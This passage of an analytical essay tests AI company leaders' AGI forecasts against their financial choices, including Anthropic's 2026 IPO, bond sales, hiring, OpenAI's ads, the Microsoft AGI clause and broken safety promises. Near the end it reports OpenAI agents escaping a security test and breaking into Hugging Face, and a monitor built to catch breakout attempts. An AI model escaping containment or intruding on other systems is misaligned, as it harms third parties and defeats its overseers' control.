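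None of the five companies has sharply shortened the useful lives of its hardware and told investors it did so because AI would soon be designing much better chips. A company that did would give outsiders more evidence about its AGI timeline.

Nadella told Patel in November 2025 that Microsoft had spread out its chip purchases because he hadn't wanted to get stuck with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation. This suggests he expected chips to improve quickly, which can't be inferred from Microsoft's depreciation range of two to six years. Anthropic, by contrast, committed to a five-year lease of Google chips through Broadcom. Contracts are harder to revise than accounting estimates, so if better chips make those obsolete after three years, Anthropic will still owe the rent. Its managers must have thought the chips would probably be worth having for most of the lease, or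 that they couldn't get enough computing power on shorter terms.

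## Selling shares and borrowing

Anthropic will pay the rent on those chips partly with money from new shareholders. In November 2026, Anthropic and its founders sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public, a record for a stock market listing. This seems odd for a company whose leaders expect AGI soon, because if they are right, the shares should soon be worth far more, and the existing owners have given up part of that gain.

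### Why selling shares looks like doubt

The economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf analyzed this problem in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984). In their example, a company's existing business is worth either $150 million or $50 million, and only its managers know which. The company can invest $100 million in a new project, but only by selling shares. The project is worth $20 million more than it costs if the existing business is strong, and $10 million more if it is weak.

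Investors who can't tell the two cases apart would value the old owners' stake at the average, $115 million. If the business is strong, the old owners would then keep 115/215 of a company worth $270 million, or $144 million. If the company did nothing, they would have $150 million, so the managers should turn down a good project rather than sell shares too cheaply. If the business is weak, the managers should sell shares. Investors can work this out, so they take a sale as a sign that the business is weak and value the old owners' stake at only $60 million.

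The suspicion is greatest when a company has plenty of cash, because it could pay for its projects without selling shares. A company that needs money should borrow before it sells shares, since a lender gets the same repayment no matter how valuable the company becomes.

A sale can still be worthwhile if the company uses the money well enough. Suppose new investors end up with a fraction s of the company. The old owners keep 1 − s, so they come out ahead only if the money raises the company's value by more than

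s ÷ (1 − s)

If they sell 20%, for example, the company has to become at least 25% more valuable, because 80% of 1.25 is 1.

### Anthropic's break-even

Anthropic sold 1.10 billion new shares to the public at $83 each and received $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) took a count of all the company's shares from an earlier version of the filing. Adding the 302 million extra shares that Anthropic eventually sold brings that count to about 13.4 billion, worth $1.11 trillion at the offer price. The new shares are 8.2% of that total, so s is 8.2% and the money has to make Anthropic 9% more valuable.

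That is easy if $83 was a fair price, because the cash itself would be worth 9% of the old company. It gets harder the more the managers think the shares are really worth.

| What a share is really worth | Value of Anthropic before the sale | Gain needed from the $91.6 billion | Gain needed per dollar raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 | $0.5 trillion | $46 billion | $0.50 |
| $83 | $1.0 trillion | $92 billion | $1 |
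| $166 | $2.0 trillion | $183 billion | $2 |
| $415 | $5.1 trillion | $458 billion | $5 |

A founder who thought AGI would make the shares worth five times the offer price should have sold them only if each dollar raised would add at least $5 to the company's value. If Anthropic spends the money on compute, and a dollar of compute supports $2 of revenue, the sale breaks even if a share is really worth $166. A founder who thought a share was worth more than that would need another reason to sell.

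Including the $26 billion of non-voting shares that seven suppliers bought at the same price raises the break-even gain to about 12%. Of that $26 billion, $12.5 billion came from Google and AMD and replaced financing they had already promised on certain conditions, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

### Did Anthropic need the money?

Anthropic wasn't short of cash. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports that it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. Mowshowitz points out that it had raised only about $141 billion in total, so it had spent very little of its investors' money. By Myers and Majluf's reasoning, investors should be suspicious when a company with this much cash sells shares.

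Its compute bill is a good reason to doubt that suspicion. Under the assumptions used earlier, its $132 billion would have lasted until early 2029 if revenue stopped growing, and until mid-2028 if half the revenue disappeared. The offering and the private sale brought in about $117 billion after fees, which extends those dates to late 2030 and mid-2029. (The earlier estimates left out the private sale.) If Amodei is right about when "powerful AI" will arrive, the revenue from it might not follow until mid-2030. Someone who believed his timeline but worried about a bad year or two before then could sensibly have sold shares to make sure the company survived.

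Such a person would find borrowing harder to turn down. Anyone who expected Anthropic's shares to rise more than 54% in five years should have preferred Broadcom's 9% loan to selling shares worth the same amount. The best defense of selling shares is again the risk of ruin, because Anthropic would have to repay Broadcom even if AGI came late, but doesn't have to repay new shareholders. Broadcom's offer is also tied to the rent on its own equipment and would have replaced only about a third of what Anthropic raised.

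Anthropic didn't hold out for a high price either. *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the valuation suggested to investors had fallen from close to $2 trillion in six weeks. (The $1.4 trillion in the title includes staff's options and unvested shares.) After investors ordered about six times the shares on offer, Anthropic raised both the price and the number of new shares. The first public trade was at $111.50, a price at which the company could perhaps have raised $31 billion more. Five days later the shares closed at $81.91.

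The founders gave up little control by selling shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells.

### Who sold

New shares made up 98% of the public offering, and the founders sold the rest. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares. Together, those sales equal the total that existing owners sold in the offering, so early investors and other staff sold nothing in it. Staff could still sell up to 10% of their restricted shares once trading opened, and some early investors had been looking for private buyers before the offering.

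Dario Amodei sold about 1.4% of his shares, unlike the founder in the earlier example, who sells almost everything. Each founder kept about 237 million shares, worth roughly $19 billion in late November. People with nearly all their wealth in one company have ordinary reasons to sell $280 million of stock, even if they expect the rest to multiply in value. Dina also reports that board members and people connected to them planned to buy up to $303 million of shares in the offering, which at least shows that some insiders didn't think the price was too high.

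The company's share sale is more informative than the founders' sales, but it is also weak evidence because it has other explanations. If 70% of sincere leaders and 85% of insincere ones would have made the same offering, an observer who was 50% confident that a leader is sincere should become 45% confident.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has put off going public until 2027 and has sold shares privately instead. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In the fall it tried to raise $30 billion more at $1.4 trillion, then cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion and the target to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). According to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), the first $11 billion arrived on November 6 and up to $9 billion more could follow.

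SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. It raised $85.7 billion, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026).

| Sale | New money | Share of the company given up | Gain needed to break even | Sold by existing owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | 14% | 17% | – |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $85.7 billion | 5% | 5% | None |
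| OpenAI, November 2026 | $11 billion so far | 1% | 1% | – |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (public and private) | $117.6 billion | 10% to 11% | 12% | $1.96 billion |

OpenAI wanted to sell more shares in its second round, but investors cut their commitments while AI shares were falling. Someone who expects AGI soon should want to sell as few shares as possible, but the small size of this round is weak evidence of Altman's confidence because it resulted from investors' doubts.

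The timing of the sale is more informative. In August Altman gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI, yet in late October OpenAI accepted a lower price rather than wait two months. Investors might not have paid more as soon as AGI arrived, because it could take a year or two to increase revenue. OpenAI also expects to spend far more than it takes in until 2030. But it had raised $122 billion that spring, and a leader who was certain of the date could surely have waited until January. If 50% of leaders who expected AGI by the end of the year would have gone ahead with the sale, and 85% of those who didn't expect it, then an observer who was 50% confident that Altman meant his August date should lower that to 37%.

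SpaceX's listing fits Musk's forecasts better. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* contrasts it with Anthropic's IPO, which may let existing shareholders sell. Someone who expected AGI soon and needed money for data centers would sell a small part of the company and keep his own shares, as Musk did. But SpaceX's shares are also a bet on rockets and satellites, so keeping them is only weak evidence that he expects AGI soon.

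### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than its leaders' interviews because people who buy shares in a listing can sue over false statements or important omissions without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law that shields many corporate forecasts from lawsuits doesn't cover first listings, so promising AGI by a certain date is risky. Warnings are much safer. A company can get into trouble for warning too little but almost never for warning too much, so its lawyers will want to include anything that might plausibly go wrong.

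The filing sounds at least as urgent about self-improving AI as Anthropic's leaders do in public. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement among the safety risks. An amendment on November 2, which Rijo quotes, cites internal estimates that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold that triggers extra safety rules. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the original filing as saying Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

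In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His date is later, but fully training a successor is harder than speeding up research. Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, includes a timeline of how its staff have used AI. The timeline dates the stage at which AI builds its successor only as "20XX?"

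The sentence about internal estimates is the best evidence in the filing. A forecast can be wrong without being dishonest, but a company that claims to have estimates either has them or doesn't, and a court could order it to produce them. If 80% of companies with sincere leaders and 50% of those with insincere ones would include the sentence, an observer's confidence that the leaders are sincere should rise from 50% to 62%. Insincere leaders might include it because Anthropic set the threshold itself, the threshold leaves room for judgment, and the warning also serves as advertising. Mowshowitz reads self-improvement as the company's core business plan, so investors had reason to see the warning as good news.

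The filing is vaguer about catastrophe than Anthropic's leaders are. It warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan notes that it acknowledges this concern exists even within Anthropic. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage saying that AI progress might also go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Amodei, by contrast, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September he warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet.

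Press accounts mostly treated the warnings as extraordinary. Ortutay notes that the risk section runs to 93 pages, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the warnings the wildest in the history of stock market listings. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely for years, had nearly the opposite reaction. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing, mentions human extinction only briefly, and hides how much profit it would give up for safety, so that it can sound like a normal company. Both reactions make sense, because the filing is alarming by Wall Street's standards but mild compared with Amodei's essays.

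Revenue growth had also slowed, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. Myers and Majluf would worry that managers had seen the slowdown coming and hurried to sell shares before investors found out. The first version of the filing, on October 26, left out full third-quarter results, and some critics accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz thought the company hadn't had time to prepare them. Anthropic published them a week later, well before the sale.

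Anthropic blamed part of the slowdown on price cuts, which cost it about $600 million of revenue, as Dina reports. It also said that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months had come from customers later found to have broken its rules, and that stricter enforcement would slow growth. By the end of October its annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month. At that pace it would grow just under fivefold in a year, about the same rate as in the third quarter. So Anthropic told investors that AI might be about to speed up its research dramatically while its sales were growing more slowly than before. Both could be true if customers take a year or more to pay for better AI, but also if better AI is becoming less valuable to them.

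### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Anthropic's website for the offering quotes its founders' letter as saying that AI could "greatly increase economic growth rates" if people manage it well. If investors believed this, that belief should already affect interest rates.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) and developed it in a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. People who expect AI to kill them have less reason still. Either way, borrowers have to offer savers more, so the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) should go up. A standard formula for it is

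real rate = impatience + (growth × how fast extra spending loses its appeal) + yearly risk of extinction

Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year and the economy grows 2% a year. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount to people's well-being, the multiplier on growth is 1, so the real interest rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. If AGI raised growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

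Uncertainty greatly weakens the effect. Suppose AGI, if it comes at all, arrives in ten years and raises growth to 30%. If AGI does arrive, a dollar paid in 30 years is worth almost nothing today, so lenders should price a 30-year bond almost entirely by the chance that AGI doesn't come. The table applies the formula to a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years.

| Chance of AGI in ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
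|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |

The results are almost identical if AGI kills everyone in year ten instead, since a dollar is then worth nothing at all.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish drew much of their evidence from surveys of forecasters in many countries, which they used to measure expected inflation, and so real interest rates, better than earlier studies had. They found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. For the case where AGI is disastrous, they cite research on how people behave when they expect to die sooner. In 2023 they concluded that markets weren't expecting AGI, good or bad, within the next 30 years.

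One reply is that markets may be wrong, and that few people could profit from correcting them. A bet on higher rates might take years to pay off, and by then AGI might have made everyone rich or killed everyone, so the winnings would be of little use. The essay answers that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be long before AGI. This is convincing for a hedge fund that can wait, but most can't wait ten years.

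Another reply is that rates might fall if the gains went to a small number of people who own AI companies, while everyone else feared losing their job, because most people would then save more. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found some support for this. Long-term rates on American bonds typically fell around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. On the standard theory, investors either became less hopeful about growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But the sample of releases is small, and bond prices respond to much other news.

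When the essay appeared in January 2023, 30-year US government bonds that protect lenders from inflation paid a real rate of about 1.5%. By the start of 2026 they paid about 2.6%. In the example above, an increase of about one percentage point corresponds to roughly a one-in-four chance of AGI within ten years. Large government deficits or central banks' sales of bonds they bought during the pandemic could explain the increase just as well. Rates this low make it unlikely that investors are nearly certain of AGI soon, but investors could still think it fairly likely. Bond rates are evidence about whether the leaders' dates are accurate, but not about whether the leaders are sincere, because AI leaders don't set the price of government bonds.

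### Borrowing for 100 years

An AI company whose leaders expect AGI to push up interest rates should borrow now, for a long time, at a fixed rate. In February 2026 Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds at an interest rate of about 6.1%. Suppose AGI arrives three years later and interest rates jump to 15%. Investors would then pay much less for those bonds, so Alphabet could buy them back for much less than it borrowed. The table shows the price for each £100 borrowed.

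| Length of the bond when sold | Price after rates rise to 15% |
|---|---|
| 5 years | £86 |
| 10 years | £63 |
| 40 years | £41 |
| 100 years | £41 |

Someone who expected AGI by 2029 would get practically all the benefit of a 100-year bond from a 40-year one. They would therefore have no particular reason to choose the 100-year bond, even though it sounds like a bold statement about the future.

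The amount is also tiny for Alphabet. The bond raised a sum equal to less than 1% of its planned capital spending for 2026, and on these figures AGI would save it about £590 million. Even that gain isn't certain, because Alphabet promised a fixed number of pounds, and those payments would become more of a burden if AGI made most things much cheaper.

Lenders take the other side of this bet. Investors offered to buy several times as many of the century bonds as Alphabet was selling. Someone who expected AGI soon should not want to buy them at 6.1%. But pension funds and life insurers owe people money many decades from now and need investments that last as long, so they may buy very long bonds without having thought about AGI.

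Companies with more skeptical leaders have borrowed in much the same way. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, Meta $30 billion in October and Amazon $15 billion in November, and each sale included 40-year bonds. They were building data centers, and companies usually pay for long-lived buildings with long-term debt. Disney and Coca-Cola both sold 100-year bonds in 1993, and the University of Oxford did so in 2017. If 90% of companies with sincere leaders would borrow like this, and 85% of the others, the bonds should raise an observer's confidence that a company's leaders are sincere from 50% to only 51%.

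A company confident that interest rates would jump could borrow far more than it needed, at 6% for 40 years, and keep the money in short-term government debt. It would lose a little each year while it waited. If rates rose to 15%, it would earn the new rate on its savings while still paying 6% on its debt, so $100 billion borrowed this way would bring in about $9 billion a year. Such a trade would be much more revealing than what Alphabet has done, because very few ordinary motives would explain it. Alphabet has mostly put its money into data centers, which it would want to build whether or not it expected rates to rise.

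## Hiring, products and preparations for AGI

AI companies also spend investors' money on staff. In January 2026, Altman told developers that OpenAI would sharply slow its hiring because AI would let it do much more with fewer people. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, 2026). If Altman's August forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 is right, OpenAI would finish this hiring at about the time AI becomes able to do most of the new employees' jobs.

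### Hiring engineers while AI writes the code

According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, so its staff grew by an average of about 115% a year between then and the March plan. Reaching the planned 8,000 by December would require almost the same growth rate.

Anthropic has grown even faster. It had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and about 950 by November 2024, when Amodei said the company had deliberately slowed its hiring because "talent density beats talent mass" (Contrary Research). By mid-2026 it had roughly 5,000, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. Over the same period Claude came to do most of the company's programming, and its engineers now ship eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026).

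Critics ask why a company like this still advertises for software engineers. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to build and checking that it works. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the same work takes about 56% of a week (6% for coding and 50% for the rest), so the engineer gets about 1.8 times as much done. Each engineer is then worth more to the company, so it has a reason to hire more. That reason disappears once AI can do the other half of the job, but American companies can usually dismiss staff at short notice if that happens.

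An employer who expected AI to match engineers in two years would still hire recruits who would repay the cost of finding and training them within that time, as most would. Hiring also costs little compared with compute. If OpenAI's 3,500 new employees cost $1 million each a year, the total would be $3.5 billion, or 2% of the $171 billion a year that OpenAI planned in July to spend on compute and infrastructure.

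Many of the new jobs are in sales. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the hiring to a push for business customers, whom OpenAI had been losing to Anthropic. A company that expects AGI soon has as much reason to hire salespeople as any other, since they can shorten the delay between AI's release and its widespread use.

Altman's January remark is harder to explain away. He said he didn't want OpenAI to hire aggressively, discover that AI could do the work, and then have awkward conversations with its staff. Either he stopped worrying about that within two months or he thought competing with Anthropic mattered more.

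OpenAI has also taken new offices in San Francisco, where it now has more than a million square feet. At $70 a square foot, a typical rent in the city, all of this space would cost about $70 million a year, which is too little to be evidence about timelines. Buying an office building for the long term, however, would be strange for a company that expected AGI to replace the people working there.

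Alphabet doesn't publish Google DeepMind's headcount. In April 2025 the press reported that DeepMind's contracts in Britain stopped some departing researchers from joining a competitor for up to a year, while Google kept paying them. If AGI is two to three years away, as Hassabis says, keeping a good researcher from a rival for one of those years could be well worth a salary. It could also be worth it to a company that doubts AGI is that close, because knowledge of how to train the best models quickly loses its value. Banks make similar arrangements with traders.

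### Paying more for people now

Meta made the largest offers. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years.

Paying so much for a person whose work AI will soon be able to do can make sense, because a short timeline can make that person's remaining work more valuable. Suppose the first company to build AGI will earn $500 billion a year from it until a competitor catches up. Getting there a day sooner is then worth about $1.4 billion, so a company with a one-in-five chance of being first should be willing to pay up to $270 million for someone who would bring the date forward by a day.

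The same researcher would be worth less to a company that expected AGI in ten years instead of two. At an interest rate of 8%, waiting another eight years reduces the value of a day's lead by 46%. Turnover matters more than discounting. Researchers take their ideas with them when they change jobs, so a day's lead gained in 2025 would probably be gone by 2035.

Meta didn't need to believe any of this to justify its offers, however. Deitke's package comes to about $63 million a year, or 0.03% of Meta's revenue in 2025. If his work raised advertising revenue by that much, it would cover his pay. Meta also spent $72 billion on data centers and other lasting assets that year, and a researcher who got 1% more out of them would save it around $700 million. The offers show how much Meta values AI talent, but they are only weak evidence of when Zuckerberg expects superintelligence.

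Companies' rules on employee shares might be more informative, because they specify dates. Employees at technology companies usually receive shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over four years. Traditionally, none vest in the first 12 months, a delay known as the cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in the spring of 2025 and abolished it that December. xAI had made a similar change in late summer.

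Suppose a recruit gets $4.8 million of shares over four years, or $100,000 a month. Without a cliff, someone who leaves after five months keeps $500,000 instead of nothing. But a recruit who expects AI to take over the job after two years will still collect only $2.4 million. To make up for that, the company would have to shorten the whole schedule to two years, but the reported changes affected only the beginning. OpenAI said new employees should be able to take risks without fearing dismissal before they had any shares. That explanation seems right, especially since other companies were trying to hire the same people.

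Employers who expect AGI soon should like four-year vesting schedules, because they owe nothing more to an employee whom AI replaces after two years. Employees who expect AGI soon should dislike the schedules for the same reason, and those with nine-figure offers are in a strong position to ask for better terms. If few have done so, they may expect to keep their jobs longer than their employers' forecasts suggest, or to have so much money after two years that they don't mind losing the rest.

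### Advertising, shopping and videos

In 2024, Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern, *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, 2026). He also described ads as a "last resort" for OpenAI's business (ExchangeWire, *Ads in Chats*, 2026). In December 2024, a spokesperson said the company had no current plans for ads (Axios, *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads*, 2024). On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on Americans using ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month plans. By then, it had also added a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, for which merchants pay a commission, and released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos.

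Soon after Sora appeared in the fall of 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that a company which thought its technology was about to run much of the economy wouldn't be chasing advertising money with fake videos. In The Algorithmic Bridge, the writer Alberto Romero says that ads turn OpenAI from a research laboratory that sells access to intelligence into a media company that sells access to attention. ExchangeWire, which covers the advertising industry, described the decision to run ads as pragmatic but said it stripped OpenAI of its "AGI narrative".

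Altman answered complaints about Sora by saying that almost all of OpenAI's research effort still went to AGI, and that it was nice to make people smile and earn some money along the way, given how much compute the company needed. Fortune (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, defended ads in a similar way, saying that they help pay for free access and so support the company's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, suggests a cynical reading, in which OpenAI expands its advertising and calls the money "access". University of Sydney (2026) argues that OpenAI turned to ads because it expected to burn through $115 billion in five years, and advertising is the most reliable way to profit from a large audience.

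Ads could bring OpenAI substantial revenue, but not enough to replace investors' money. Meta earns about $57 a year from each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who use its apps every day. If ChatGPT had a billion users and earned a quarter as much from each, it would take in about $14 billion a year. That is more than a third of the revenue OpenAI expected in 2026, but it would cover only about one month of its planned spending on compute and infrastructure.

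Ads also suit a company that is short of chips, because a new subscriber needs more compute, while an ad shown to an existing ChatGPT user needs very little. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because existing subscribers were using so much compute, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

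Critics have a stronger argument about timing. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* argues that OpenAI is unlikely to break the hold of Google, Meta and Amazon on advertising in the near term. If most of the profit from ads will come in the 2030s, ads are worth less to someone who expects AGI by 2028. OpenAI also still had alternatives when it turned to ads, its "last resort", since it raised $122 billion from investors two months later. But a few hundred engineers can start an advertising business that makes money in its first year, so the decision doesn't depend on profits in the 2030s.

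OpenAI closed the Sora app in March 2026, about six months after launching it, which suggests that the company wasn't willing to use scarce chips for entertainment for long. This supports Altman's case a little, though a company that cared only about profit might also have closed an expensive app whose novelty was wearing off.

### The AGI clause

For years, OpenAI's main contract with Microsoft let OpenAI alone decide when it had built AGI, and a declaration could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune (2025)).

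Leaked documents defined AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*. This left unclear whether OpenAI would have to earn the profits before declaring AGI. If so, AGI could hardly arrive before the 2030s, however capable its models were, because OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030. If a system only had to be capable of earning the profits, OpenAI could have declared AGI based on a sales forecast.

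The companies rewrote the contract in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and again in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder reports that the April 2026 version removed the AGI clause.

| Question | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived? | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | The main terms no longer depend on it |
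| How long can Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products? | AGI could end its rights | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusively |
| How long can Microsoft use OpenAI's confidential research methods? | – | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | – |
| How long does OpenAI share revenue with Microsoft? | – | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 whatever happens, up to a fixed total |

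OpenAI negotiated the October terms from a weak position. It needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional company, and stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't do so by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. In return, Microsoft got the right to use models built after AGI and to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

OpenAI's concession to Microsoft fits a long AGI timeline better than a short one. If OpenAI's leaders expected AGI at the end of 2027, they were giving Microsoft five years' use of the most valuable technology in the world, whereas if they expected it in 2035, they were giving away nothing, because Microsoft's rights would expire before AGI arrived. Leaders who expected AGI soon could still have made the concession, since a company that can't raise money may never reach AGI.

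Microsoft demanded rights to models built after AGI, even though Nadella has said that he doesn't expect AGI, as the contract defined it, anytime soon. The expert panel was enough to protect Microsoft against a false declaration. The rights would matter mainly if real AGI arrived by 2032, so Microsoft's negotiators must have thought there was some chance that it would. The chance needn't have been large, because Microsoft had the stronger bargaining position and could ask for everything.

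The April revision is stranger, because anyone confident of AGI by the end of 2026 should have been very reluctant to accept it. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Under the October terms, a verified AGI at the end of 2026 would have ended these payments four years earlier than the April terms do. OpenAI's July forecast implies revenue of about $725 billion from 2027 to 2030, and 20% of that is $145 billion. The real amount may be much smaller because the payments are capped, at a level the companies haven't published.

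Nadella should also have been reluctant. If AGI was a long way off, the October terms would have given Microsoft a share of OpenAI's revenue well into the 2030s, but the April terms end that share in 2030. So each company gave up what would have been most valuable to it if its leader's public statements were right.

OpenAI and Microsoft probably weren't bargaining mainly about the date of AGI. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies, which the April terms allow. Microsoft no longer has to share revenue with OpenAI. Both also avoided a dispute in which a panel of experts would have had to decide what AGI means, with tens of billions of dollars at stake. The prospect of such a dispute might have put off investors when OpenAI listed its shares. If 60% of leaders who expected AGI by 2028 would have accepted the April terms, compared with 85% of other leaders, an observer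 who was 50% confident in Altman's sincerity should have lowered that to 41%.

### OpenAI's promises on safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it had no solution to this problem and that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

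The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it applied to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's compute tripled every year, the promised amount would be under 7% of the total by mid-2024 and about 2% by mid-2025. The wording was also ambiguous. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team who said nobody ever explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year.

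OpenAI didn't keep its promise under any of these readings. Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got close to its 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, mostly on the company's oldest hardware.

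OpenAI has some excuses. ChatGPT had become far more popular than the company expected, and chips were scarce. After the resignations, Altman and Brockman said OpenAI would concentrate on rigorously testing the models it was developing, which is a respectable view of how to make AI safe. OpenAI moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Holmes defended the idea in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had good reason to be skeptical.

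But the precaution was affordable, and a leader who believed OpenAI's announcement should have provided the chips. If 35% of leaders who sincerely expected AGI soon would have let the promise lapse, and 60% of other leaders would have, then the broken promise should lower an observer's confidence in Altman's sincerity from 50% to 37%. The first figure is that high because someone can expect AGI soon without being very afraid of it. In an interview for the same New Yorker article, Altman said his "vibes" were at odds with much of traditional AI safety. The broken promise may be better evidence of how dangerous he thinks AGI will be than of when he expects it.

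OpenAI's new team names are even weaker evidence, because a company can call a product team anything it likes. In 2026 it renamed the group that releases its products "AGI Deployment", weeks after dissolving another safety-minded team called Mission Alignment, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*.

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also built a system to monitor its most capable models for attempts to break out or steal data. The system uses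 about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. OpenAI won't charge customers for this compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026)). In September the company again paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)).

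These pauses came at a bad time for OpenAI. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that the company had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, and that investors were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down. For someone who expected AGI by the end of 2026, a two-week pause took up about a tenth of the time left.

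Liu also reports that online skeptics suspected "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a real safety pause from an excuse. Fortune (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on products continued throughout. And any company whose software had broken into another company would have to improve its security, if only for legal reasons. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's managers think their current models are dangerous, but weaker evidence about AGI. If 60% of sincere leaders and 45% of insincere ones would have paused, confidence in Altman's sincerity should rise from 50% to 57%.

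### The OpenAI Foundation's slow giving

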